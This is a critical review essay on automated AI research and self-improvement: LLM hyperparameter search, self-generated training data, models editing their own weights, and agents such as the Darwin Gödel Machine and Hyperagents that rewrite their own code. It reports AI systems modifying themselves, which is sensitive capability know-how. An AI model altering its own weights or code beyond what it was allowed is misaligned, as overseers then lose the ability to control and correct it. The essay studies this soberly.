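Karpathy's autoresearch was not compared with an ordinary search given the same resources. Some critics said it had merely rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of tuning models automatically. Karpathy replied that earlier neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison" because his agent could write arbitrary code and learn from its previous experiments.

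Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, put the dispute to a test. They used the public version of Karpathy's script, which trains a model of about 50 million parameters. Every method got 24 hours of training time on one GPU, in runs of five minutes, and they repeated each search with three seeds. Most methods could change only 14 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of each update, while some agents could rewrite the code. The score is the model's error on text outside its training set, so lower is better:

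| Method | What it could change | Best score, with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting script | nothing | about 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | any code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

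TPE, a standard statistical method that estimates which settings good runs have in common, clearly beat the agents that used the smaller Qwen model. Ferreira and colleagues say that the agent with Opus 4.6 also did worse than TPE, but the gap is 0.0002, a small fraction of the variation between seeds, so the two are tied. The tie still counts against the agent, because the 24 hours exclude time spent running the LLM, and TPE needs no LLM.

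LLMs made poor use of earlier failures. In two of the systems where an LLM guided the choice of settings, 48% and 61% of runs ran out of memory, even though the LLM saw every earlier result. That is about the same as random search, at 56%, and far above TPE, at 11%. Centaur compensates by combining an LLM with CMA-ES, an older method that keeps a running estimate of the best settings, how widely to search around them and which ones should change together. The LLM sees these estimates and chooses the settings in 30% of trials. Centaur's lead over TPE is about twice its standard error, which is promising but not conclusive after three searches each.

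LLMs have improved since Opus 4.6. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Agents based on Claude Fable and Claude Opus 5 led when compared at equal time, number of experiments or output tokens. Prime Intellect warns that real improvements in this contest are hard to tell from random variation between training runs. It also launched at least three attempts with most models and continued the best one after 24 hours, which favours lucky attempts. To limit the effect of luck, one track of the speedrun accepts only results that pass a statistical noise threshold. On that track, Prime Intellect found that OpenAI's Codex could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

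### Post-training a model of 30 billion parameters

A five-minute run is quick to repeat, but with a large model each repetition may take days on many GPUs. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) ran a search under these conditions at Amazon to improve post-training, the further training that adapts a finished language model to particular tasks. They used a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters and entered the result in an NVIDIA contest on logic puzzles.

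The search ran for four rounds over several weeks. In each round, one agent reran the baseline to measure noise, and seven others tried different changes to the data or the training settings. Another agent then read the results and wrote instructions for the next round. Every agent started from the same human-written code, not from the best version from an earlier round. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that built on each other's unfinished work, but unnoticed differences accumulated until nobody could tell which change had helped.

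| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal and leaderboard scores rose together until round 3. In that round, the agents raised accuracy on the internal test's equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. In a follow-up test, the agents gave equation puzzles less weight in training, and the internal score on those puzzles fell while the leaderboard score did not. For round 4, the coordinating agent asked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, which reached 0.86. On 1 June 2026 the entry ranked eighth of about 4,000, and the leading entry had 0.87.

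People had written fixed rules requiring the coordinating agent to treat the leaderboard as the final authority and to watch the gap between the two scores. The agent applied these rules well, but it did not have to work out for itself that the internal score might be wrong. Shi and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe this change of strategy as the system discovering that its own measurement had become misleading.

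Shi and colleagues also call the 0.86 a held-out score, but the coordinating agent received leaderboard results after every round, so the search could fit the leaderboard too. The last two rounds each gained 0.01, and by round 2 the team had found that results varied too much between seeds to trust small internal gains. They acknowledge that the result comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated.

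The system has also post-trained Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. Those runs show that the software works at that size, but not that the recipes were good, because there was no human entry to compare them with. The contest compares the system with human entrants on the smaller model, but their budgets were not equal, and it includes no conventional tuning method given the same GPUs.

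### From small models to large ones

The best direct evidence that a small-scale discovery can matter at large scale comes from human researchers. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, analysed 77 records in the nanoGPT speedrun, where contributors cut the training time of a 124-million-parameter model from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The third record introduced a new optimiser, Muon, which was later used to train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But the records include only ideas that worked in the speedrun, and we can't infer from Muon's success how many others failed to carry over to larger models.

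Four of the records, all from late 2025 and early 2026, credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rates none of the four as a deep idea. It also says that they resemble recent human records, and that four cases are too few to establish a difference between the two groups. One agent found that a setting had had no effect in the compiled code for months. A bug fix like that helps only that program, whereas a better optimiser can help almost any model.

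ASI-ARCH provides some evidence on whether designs found by automated search on small models also work on larger ones. About 70% of the designs that advanced from 20 million parameters still did well at 340 million, and all five designs tested at 1.3 billion kept some lead over DeltaNet. These figures do not give the correlation between small and large runs, because designs that failed the small test were never trained at a larger size. To estimate it, a laboratory would have to train a random sample of all candidates at both sizes.

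The rejected candidates matter because some could be valuable at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by METR, found that the largest gains in training efficiency came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Suppose one change saves 5% of the computing at every model size, while another wastes 5% on a small model but saves 20% on a large one. A search on small models would keep the first and discard the second, however often it repeated the tests. Testing at two or three small sizes could reveal that the second change improves with scale.

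## Training data and weights that a model produces for itself

Trial training runs can test not only architectures but also training data, including data that a language model has written for itself. A search for such data involves checking whether an example is correct and whether training on it makes the model better, and people often confuse these two checks.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 additions, such as 17 + 25 = 42, and a calculator confirms them all. If the model already gives each right answer with a probability *p* of 0.999, the dataset is correct but almost useless for training. Training on an example raises *p* by changing the model's weights, and the size of that change is roughly proportional to 1 − *p*. Each of these sums therefore changes the weights only about one five-hundredth as much as a problem with *p* = 0.5 would.

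Training a model on correct data can barely help it, even when the data contains facts the model does not know. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes an experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered about 33% of questions on passages that it could not see. Training the model on the passages barely raised the score. It had presumably learned to continue their sentences but not to use their facts in an answer. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, likewise describes learning new knowledge from small, specialised collections of text as highly data-inefficient.

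Checking an answer against a key is quick, but measuring the training effect needs a training run.

### STaR and the known answer

In STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, people supply problems with known answers, and the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer for each. A program discards every attempt with a wrong answer, and the model trains on the rest. The updated model can then attempt the problems again. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese review of self-improvement research, treats STaR as the earliest method of this kind.

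Comparing a model's answers with an answer key does not test its reasoning. Suppose a model properly solves 40% of a set of five-option questions and guesses the rest. It will guess right on a fifth of the remaining 60%, or 12% of all questions. STaR would keep attempts on 52% of the questions, and almost a quarter of those attempts would contain reasoning that did not lead to the answer. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a number that the model has to calculate.

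Filtering by correctness also favours problems the model has little left to learn from. If the model tries 1,000 problems that it solves 90% of the time and 1,000 that it solves 10% of the time, the filter keeps about 900 easy examples and only 100 hard ones, even though the hard ones would probably teach it more.

### SEAL and the cost of measuring the training effect

SEAL, the MIT system behind the experiment with the passages, rewards a model for writing material that it learns from. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which might restate the facts or spell out what follows from them. In the inner loop, SEAL fine-tunes the model on this text, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the passage. In the outer loop, the model writes several self-edits, and SEAL trains it on those that improved the test score so that it learns to write better ones.

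After two rounds of the outer loop, accuracy on the questions reached 47.0%, compared with 32.7% before the model was trained on the passages. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the small model's notes were even more useful as training data than notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Apparently, rewarding the small model for how well its notes worked as training data taught it something about writing them that general ability did not provide. In another experiment, on reasoning tasks with only a few examples each, SEAL raised the success rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 20% to 72.5%. For such tasks, the self-edit can also specify training settings, such as the learning rate.

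The disadvantage is that every self-edit needs its own fine-tuning run and test. If there are *R* rounds, *P* passages and *K* self-edits per passage, then

total time = *R* · *P* · *K* · (time to fine-tune + time to test).

Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that one self-edit takes tens of seconds. At 30 seconds each, two rounds with 500 passages and ten self-edits per passage would take 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days on one machine. A model ten times as large would need about five weeks. A laboratory could test the self-edits within a round in parallel, because they do not depend on each other, but would still have to pay for the computing. Checking 10,000 answers against an answer key, as STaR does, would take less than a second.

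SEAL's reward is also noisy when a passage has few questions. With five questions, each answer is worth 20 percentage points, so one lucky answer may decide which self-edit SEAL keeps.

The reward doesn't measure whether the model retains what it already knew, so a self-edit can earn full marks on the new passage while damaging the model's answers about earlier ones. According to El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial que puede escribir su propio* (2025), the MIT researchers found that performance on earlier tasks fell considerably as the model applied more self-edits, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Adding old questions to every test would reveal the damage but make each test longer. The SEAL researchers suggest keeping facts in an external memory and updating the weights only for experience that has a lasting effect on behaviour.

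### R-Zero and agreement without an answer key

STaR and SEAL both depend on questions with known answers. R-Zero does not need them. It makes two models from the same base model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that attempts each one several times. For training, it treats the solver's most common answer to a problem as correct. It trains the two models in turn.

The challenger earns the highest reward when the solver succeeds on about half its attempts. As there is no answer key, success here means agreeing with the most common answer. If *a* is the share of attempts that agree, a simple reward of this shape is

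reward = 1 − 2 |*a* − ½|,

which is 1 when half the attempts agree and falls to 0 when all of them do. The reward is a substitute for measuring the training effect. A problem that the solver always gets right has little to teach it, and one that it never gets right gives it no successful attempt to learn from. R-Zero can therefore look for useful problems without fine-tuning a model on each one, as SEAL would have to.

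R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, however, after several rounds the labels became less accurate and the solver's performance declined.

Voting can produce wrong labels. Suppose a problem has only two plausible answers and the solver makes nine independent attempts. The majority is right 73% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the solver already has, including a tendency to make a particular mistake.

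For example, suppose the solver is asked for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 30 miles an hour and returns by the same road at 60. The answer is 40 miles an hour, because the car spends twice as long on the slower leg. If seven of the solver's ten attempts give 45, R-Zero labels 45 as correct and trains the solver away from the right answer. In the next round, perhaps nine attempts will give 45, so agreement will have risen while accuracy fell. More attempts would not help, because they would repeat the same mistake. An answer key is a stronger evaluator because any errors in it do not depend on the solver's answers.

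R-Zero's reward for the challenger makes this problem worse because it favours problems on which only half the attempts agree, where a vote is least reliable. The most common answer may well be right if the other half of the answers are scattered over many numbers, but if they all give the same rival answer, the result of the vote is close to chance. The challenger also has to write harder problems as the solver improves, so the labels will probably become somewhat less accurate even without any repeated mistakes.

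Absolute Zero, a similar system, has a model write its own problems but runs code to check the answers. This keeps the evaluator outside the model, but it limits the problems to those whose answers a program can check.

### Editing another model's weights

STaR, SEAL and R-Zero use training to change a model's weights, which are its learned parameters. In November 2026 two research groups instead had language models write code that changed chosen weights directly.

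The first was a group at MIT. In a blog post of 2 November, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues described giving GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The small model often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Of its first 96 answers, 85 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*.

Astra could inspect the weights in Python and run the small model up to 50 times on practice problems. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern that two layers wrote into the model's internal state, and weakened that pattern by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, which probably accounts for most of the improvement.

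Astra had much less success with Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely repeats itself. Its best edit raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7%. The comparison suggests that Astra removed an obstacle to abilities the Qwen model already had, rather than teaching it mathematics. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, says Astra probably learned how to make such edits from earlier experiments by people.

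### A model that edited its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, edit itself in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint led by the University of Illinois. Of the two studies, only this one is self-targeting. In the MIT study, Astra repaired a small Qwen model that plays no part in building, training or running Astra, so Astra gained nothing from the repair.

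Each session began with the model's graded answers to 256 practice math problems. The model could then read and change its weights in Python, with all training tools blocked, and run itself up to 20 times. It mostly used these runs to compare the original and edited versions on the same problems with the same random seeds. In the main experiment, the researchers' software also tested the chosen edit once on 256 reserved problems that the session could not otherwise use. After seeing the result, the model either submitted the edit or withdrew it.

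Fan and colleagues report eight sessions. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 490 held-out problems with eight answers each:

| Session | Edit | Reserved problems | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | raised one setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | altered the output of layer 63 along one direction | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | none kept | – | – |
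| 5 | changed the decay rate in layer 62 | +0.2 | withdrawn |
| 6 | changed the decay rate in 9 layers | +0.2 | withdrawn |
| 8 | raised one setting by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The best session raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. This gain of 6.6 points (95% interval 5.0 to 8.1) is very unlikely to be luck. The gain in session 1 is too small to distinguish from no change. Five of the eight sessions ended without a submitted edit, as did two earlier sessions under a slightly different procedure.

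The reserved problems were useful for filtering edits but did not reliably show how large a gain would be. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same result on these problems, yet one session's edit barely helped on the held-out test and the other's helped the most. This is partly due to noise, since each result on the reserved problems had a standard error of 1.2 points. The check on these problems also cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, whereas the held-out test allowed 16,384.

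Every session began with the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Fan and colleagues nevertheless describe each edit as "improving on the last", because each submitted edit replaced the previous one as the model in use, and the three happened to arrive in order from worst to best. Three unequal results in random order have a one-in-six chance of arriving in that order. The researchers leave it to future work to have an edited model run the next session on itself.

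As in the MIT study, most of the improvement probably came from the model finishing more of its answers. The edit from session 8 reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%, a fall of 7.5 points, and accuracy rose by 6.6 points. With the edit from session 2, that share fell by 4.8 points and accuracy rose by 4.0. The edit from session 8 also added the same number to one setting in every linear-attention layer. A conventional tuning method could search for a good value of that number without reasoning about the weights.

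The smaller models in the same family did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4-billion one withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve anything. The 9-billion one tested its edit only on problems it already got wrong, which could not reveal a loss of accuracy, and submitted a change that cut its held-out score from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they analyse only one such session for each smaller model, which is weak evidence for a trend. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), produced by the outlet's automated newsroom, found no independent replication by 26 November.

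### Beyond mathematics and code

Improvements found on mathematics problems can carry over to other work when the fault is general. The MIT edit also raised the small model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 21.0% to 62.3%. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with very strong noise, and the undamaged model repaired the copy using only text-based mathematics problems. The copy's accuracy on six image benchmarks rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. The fault was unusually easy to find, because the largest weight in the damaged matrix was 1,397 times the typical one, and no other matrix that the model compared had a ratio above about 162.

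Teaching a model something new in another field is harder because the loop needs an evaluator for that field. SEAL works on ordinary factual passages, but only if someone supplies questions and answers. R-Zero needs no answer key, but it has to detect when two answers agree. This is easy for numbers but hard for essays, since two good essays on the same subject may have hardly a sentence in common. R-Zero's gain on general reasoning benchmarks is encouraging, though those questions also have definite answers.

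A model can grade its own essays, as Meta's Self-Rewarding Language Models do with their answers. This removes the need for an answer key, but the model may make the same mistakes in grading as in writing, much as the solver's votes in R-Zero repeat the solver's mistakes. People could instead compare the essays that a model writes before and after each update. At ten minutes per comparison, one person would need about 42 working weeks to judge the 10,000 self-edits in the earlier example.

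## Agents that rewrite their own code

Most agents that edit themselves rewrite the scaffold, which is the code around the model, and leave the model's weights unchanged. Such an edit needs no training run, but testing it still requires running the new agent on many tasks.

A better scaffold can improve the same model's results. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, a scaffold that makes five independent attempts and picks a correct one whenever there is one would succeed about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Extra attempts do not help if the model never solves the problem. Tools can help the model solve more problems, for instance by letting it run a calculation instead of guessing the result, but the model still has to choose the right calculation. The fixed model therefore probably limits how much a better scaffold can help, although nobody knows that limit in advance.

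Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, found signs of such a ceiling. Working at Scale AI, they had coding agents improve the scaffolds of other agents, which all ran on GPT-4.1 mini. They tried seven versions of the coding agent on five tasks, three times each, which makes 105 runs. The version with the highest average had these results:

| Task | Starting scaffold | Improved scaffold |
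|---|---|---|
| GAIA, questions that take several steps | 7% | 26% |
| TAU-Bench Retail, customer service with tools | 38% | 55% |
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 61% | 73% |
| GPQA, science questions | 60% | 64% |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 87% | 86% |

The three tasks that depend on tools improved much more than the two that depend mainly on reasoning. Raising the number of evaluations from 2 to 32 also did not help with GPQA or MATH. MATH was at 87%, which left little room for improvement, so GPQA is better evidence that the model limited the results.

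### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The coding agents in VeRO edited other agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had a coding agent edit itself. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on a benchmark instead of proving that it will help. The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. The search then repeated four steps 80 times:

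1. **Choose a parent.** An archive holds every agent so far that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
2. **Edit.** The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature. It then receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
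3. **Test in stages.** The child attempts 10 tasks, mainly to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. In the main experiment, only a child that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two went on to another 140.
4. **Archive.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

A simplified selection rule shows how the first step spreads the search. Under this rule, an agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its weight, which is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 40% and has three children has a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30% and has no children has a weight of 0.30. The search would pick the lower-scoring agent three times as often until it had children.

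The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real Python software, and the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The Polyglot search used only 50 of the tasks, and the best agent scored 38% on those. The starting agent did equally well on the 50 tasks and the full set, so the best agent's lower score on the full set is probably another case of the winner's curse.

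Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Over successive generations, the agents gained the ability to view selected lines of a file and to replace a single piece of text. They also started making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them.

A human engineer might well have added these features early on, and the simple starting agent left plenty of room for them. Ursekar and colleagues also saw larger gains when the starting agent was simpler. Their coding agents improved a minimal agent by up to 11.5 percentage points on GAIA and a more sophisticated one by up to 6.9.

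The DGM's improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent.

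Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations, which are repeats of the search with one component removed. In the first, the original agent made all the edits instead of the improved agents, and the search made early gains that then tapered off. The second had no archive, so each edit built on the latest working agent, and one poor edit made later progress harder. The full system did better than either ablation on both benchmarks.

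A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The scores are now outdated because newer models start much higher.

### Why the best agent may not be the best parent

The DGM favors high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that they will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the DGM, the correlation, weighted toward agents that had taken more tests, was only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. Some of this weakness must come from noise, since an agent's score on a few dozen tasks is uncertain. But an agent can also score well because of a feature that helps with the benchmark without improving its ability to edit agents.

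The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges a parent by its whole family, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

family estimate = tests passed by the family / tests taken by the family.

In this invented family tree, agents A and B have two children each, and every agent has taken 60 tests:

| Parent | Parent's result | First child | Second child | Family estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 (50%) | 24 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 75 of 180 (42%) |
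| B | 24 of 60 (40%) | 30 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 87 of 180 (48%) |

The DGM would favour A because it has a higher score than B and the same number of children. But B is the better choice for a third edit, because both of its edits so far improved the agent and both of A's made it worse.

HGM draws a random value from a distribution around each agent's estimate and edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is narrower for families with more tests, and all the distributions narrow as the budget runs out. In the example, B's draw would beat A's about 90% of the time before the distributions narrow with the budget. B's second child is also a candidate. Its estimate is higher than B's, at 55%, but it is based on a third as many tests.

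HGM also tests agents one task at a time and can switch agents after any task, whereas the DGM runs each new agent on a whole batch of tasks. If a new agent fails its first nine tasks, HGM can run the tenth test on a more promising agent.

The family estimate correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant, so the estimate did not include the score it was meant to predict. HGM's advantage over the DGM depends partly on how the agents are weighted. When every agent counted equally, the SWE-bench correlation was 0.51 for HGM and 0.41 for the DGM.

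There is only weak evidence that choosing better parents leads to better agents. After 800 test attempts each, HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The evidence that HGM saves time is stronger, since it used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231. But part of that saving probably came from running edits and tests in parallel, which is unrelated to how HGM chooses parents.

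In a longer search on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The starting agent, which ran on GPT-5 mini, had already scored slightly higher than the DGM's best agent in 2025. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, scored 39.6% with the same model. Wang and colleagues call the result human-level, which is fair for this benchmark, but HGM's agent solved only one more task than SWE-agent.

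### Hyperagents and an editable improver

DGM agents follow a procedure written by people to turn their benchmark logs into a proposed change, and they cannot alter that procedure. The DGM also depends on the fact that the benchmark and editing an agent are both coding tasks, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at editing agents. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not get better at editing agents that way.

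Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a project at Meta, remove the fixed procedure. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. People still set the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents. The table gives median scores on test tasks over five runs, where 1 is a perfect score except in robotics:

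| Domain | Starting agent | Hyperagents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (Polyglot) | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307, original DGM |
| Predicting whether a conference accepts a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.630, an existing AI reviewer |
| Writing reward functions for a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348, the default reward |
| Grading Olympiad mathematics | 0.0 | 0.610 | 0.670, an existing AI grader |

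The gain of about 0.7 on paper review overstates how much the agents' judgement improved. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5, so the improvement in judgement is closer to 0.2. The hyperagents improved by replacing instructions to be "rigorous" with checklists and decision rules.

In robotics, the agents practised writing rewards for walking, then had to write a reward for raising the robot's torso as high as possible. The hyperagents' rewards almost always made the robot jump, while those from a DGM that people had customised for these domains often made it only stand tall. The customised DGM still scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 in robotics, and neither score differed statistically significantly from the hyperagents' score. The unmodified DGM scored zero on both. The clearest benefit of hyperagents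 is therefore that nobody had to customise them by hand.

The meta agents built tools for their own work, including a record of scores across generations and a store of notes. According to one note, the reviewer from generation 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, the one from generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine their strengths.

### Weco's AIDE²

The company Weco AI applied the idea to agents that do AI research. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post about the July announcement, calls the work the first real evidence of self-improving AI, but this overlooks the DGM's results from the year before. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues published the details in September in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

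AIDE² runs one search inside another. An inner agent receives a program and tries to raise its score. It has a fixed sum of money for each task, so it cannot get a better score by spending more. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, including how it chooses which solution to work on and what it stores in memory. The tasks cover machine learning, algorithms for hard combinatorial problems, and scaffolds for other agents. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if the inner agent's solutions achieve a higher average score on data that the inner agent never sees.

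Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them beat the best version so far. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two more complete runs found fewer successful rewrites, two and four.

Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four benchmarks that they had not used in the search: ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests; MLE-Bench, which uses machine-learning competitions; FML-Bench, which uses research code; and a weather-forecasting task based on WeatherBench 2. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four. An earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final one on MLE-Bench and the weather task, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere. The weather result is striking because the search had included nothing similar, though it is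 only one task. On that task, both evolved agents found the same kind of improvement in all three runs, while the production agent found a comparable one in at most one run.

The starting agent always works on its highest-scoring solution, so almost everything it tries descends from one draft. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as making conservative edits or aggressive rewrites. It favours strategies that have done well but gives some extra weight to those it has seldom tried. Every five steps, it also takes the best solution so far and continues it with a different strategy.

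The search also shortened the prompts. The starting agent put its full history into every prompt for a new solution, so the prompts grew longer and more expensive. The final agent sent a short summary instead and, when errors were frequent, a few recent error messages. This made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more of the budget for experiments.

One of the changes, a new rule that penalised solutions whose scores looked too good, never altered which solution the agent chose in the held-out runs. Srikanth and colleagues say they do not know which of the other changes produced the gains.

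### Narrow searches and uneven transfer

AIDE² changed the inner agent's search method and memory, but coding agents often try less ambitious edits. In every VeRO round after the first, more than half of the edits included a prompt change. Edits also became much less varied after the first round, perhaps because the agents went back to prompts when a larger change failed. Making only narrow edits seems to lower scores. Agents that could edit the whole scaffold scored an average of 0.61 across the five tasks, compared with 0.54 for agents that could change only prompts, tool descriptions and settings.

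Improvements for one model may not help another. Ursekar and colleagues had one version of their agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, write scaffolds for GPT-4.1 mini, then tested the best ones with other models. In 12 tests, eight scores rose, three fell and one stayed the same. The scaffold for customer service raised Sonnet 4.5's score by 22 points, while the one for the GAIA benchmark lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 6. Most of the other changes were small enough to be noise, since the test sets had only about 100 tasks each. A company that replaces its model may therefore have to repeat part of the search.

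A scaffold can also fit one task too closely. One edit in VeRO added a multi-step verification tool, which raised the score on GAIA by almost 6 points but lowered the score on SimpleQA by 18, because simple questions did not need the tool.

### An equal-budget test for recursion

An agent that gets better at tasks has not necessarily got better at improving agents. To test for recursion, a researcher can give the original improver and the improved one the same starting agent, the same model and the same budget. Let *G*(*I*, *A*, *B*) be the gain on held-out tasks when improver *I* spends budget *B* on agent *A*. The improved improver *I*₁ passes if

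*G*(*I*₁, *A*, *B*) > *G*(*I*₀, *A*, *B*),

where *I*₀ is the original. Passing once shows that one round of gains helped the next. For gains to keep building, *I*₂ would have to beat *I*₁ in the same way, and so on.

Neither VeRO nor the main AIDE² run has an agent rewrite its own code, although Weco calls the AIDE² run recursive self-improvement. VeRO's coding agents never improved. In the AIDE² run, Weco's production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 proposals, so improvements to the inner agent did not make the next proposal any better.

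The DGM provides stronger evidence of recursion in coding. When its improved agents made the edits, they made more progress in 80 iterations than the original agent did. But the same number of iterations can take different amounts of computing, because an agent that makes several attempts at each task may use much more per edit. Wang and colleagues made no such comparison for HGM. They compared ways of choosing parents, all of which let improved agents do the editing.

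Hyperagents provide the strongest positive result. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had been developed on paper review and robotics tasks, froze them, and gave them 50 iterations to produce a grader for Olympiad mathematics. The best graders scored a median of 0.63, while those from the original meta agent scored zero. Transferring only the meta agent to the new domain gave 0.62, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.10, so the benefit came from the meta agents' skill at improving other agents. Agents from the customised DGM gained nothing in the same test.

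The original meta agent's zero exaggerates the difference, because the starting grader, like the paper reviewer, gave answers in the wrong format, and fixing that would bring a large gain at once. The advantage also shrank in a longer experiment, in which both meta agents could keep editing themselves. After 200 iterations, the transferred hyperagents scored 0.64 and those that started from scratch scored 0.61, not a significant difference. The hyperagents that started from scratch may have caught up, or scores may have been approaching a limit that hid a lasting advantage. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

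Weco ran its own version, which it calls the ignition test. In July the company had claimed "Level-1" recursive self-improvement, according to AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026). The ignition test is for a stronger form, in which an evolved agent improves agents better than the production agent that created it. Each agent took the outer role for three runs of 50 steps, starting with the same inner agent. The evolved agent's runs ended with an average score of 0.780, and the production agent's with 0.782. The evolved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to show that it was faster. They do not claim to have shown the stronger form of recursion.

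All these averages are close to 0.778, the main run's final score. Gemini 3 Flash, the model behind every inner agent, may not be able to score much higher on these tasks with any scaffold. If so, even a much better improver could not have finished far ahead, and speed would be a better measure than the final score.

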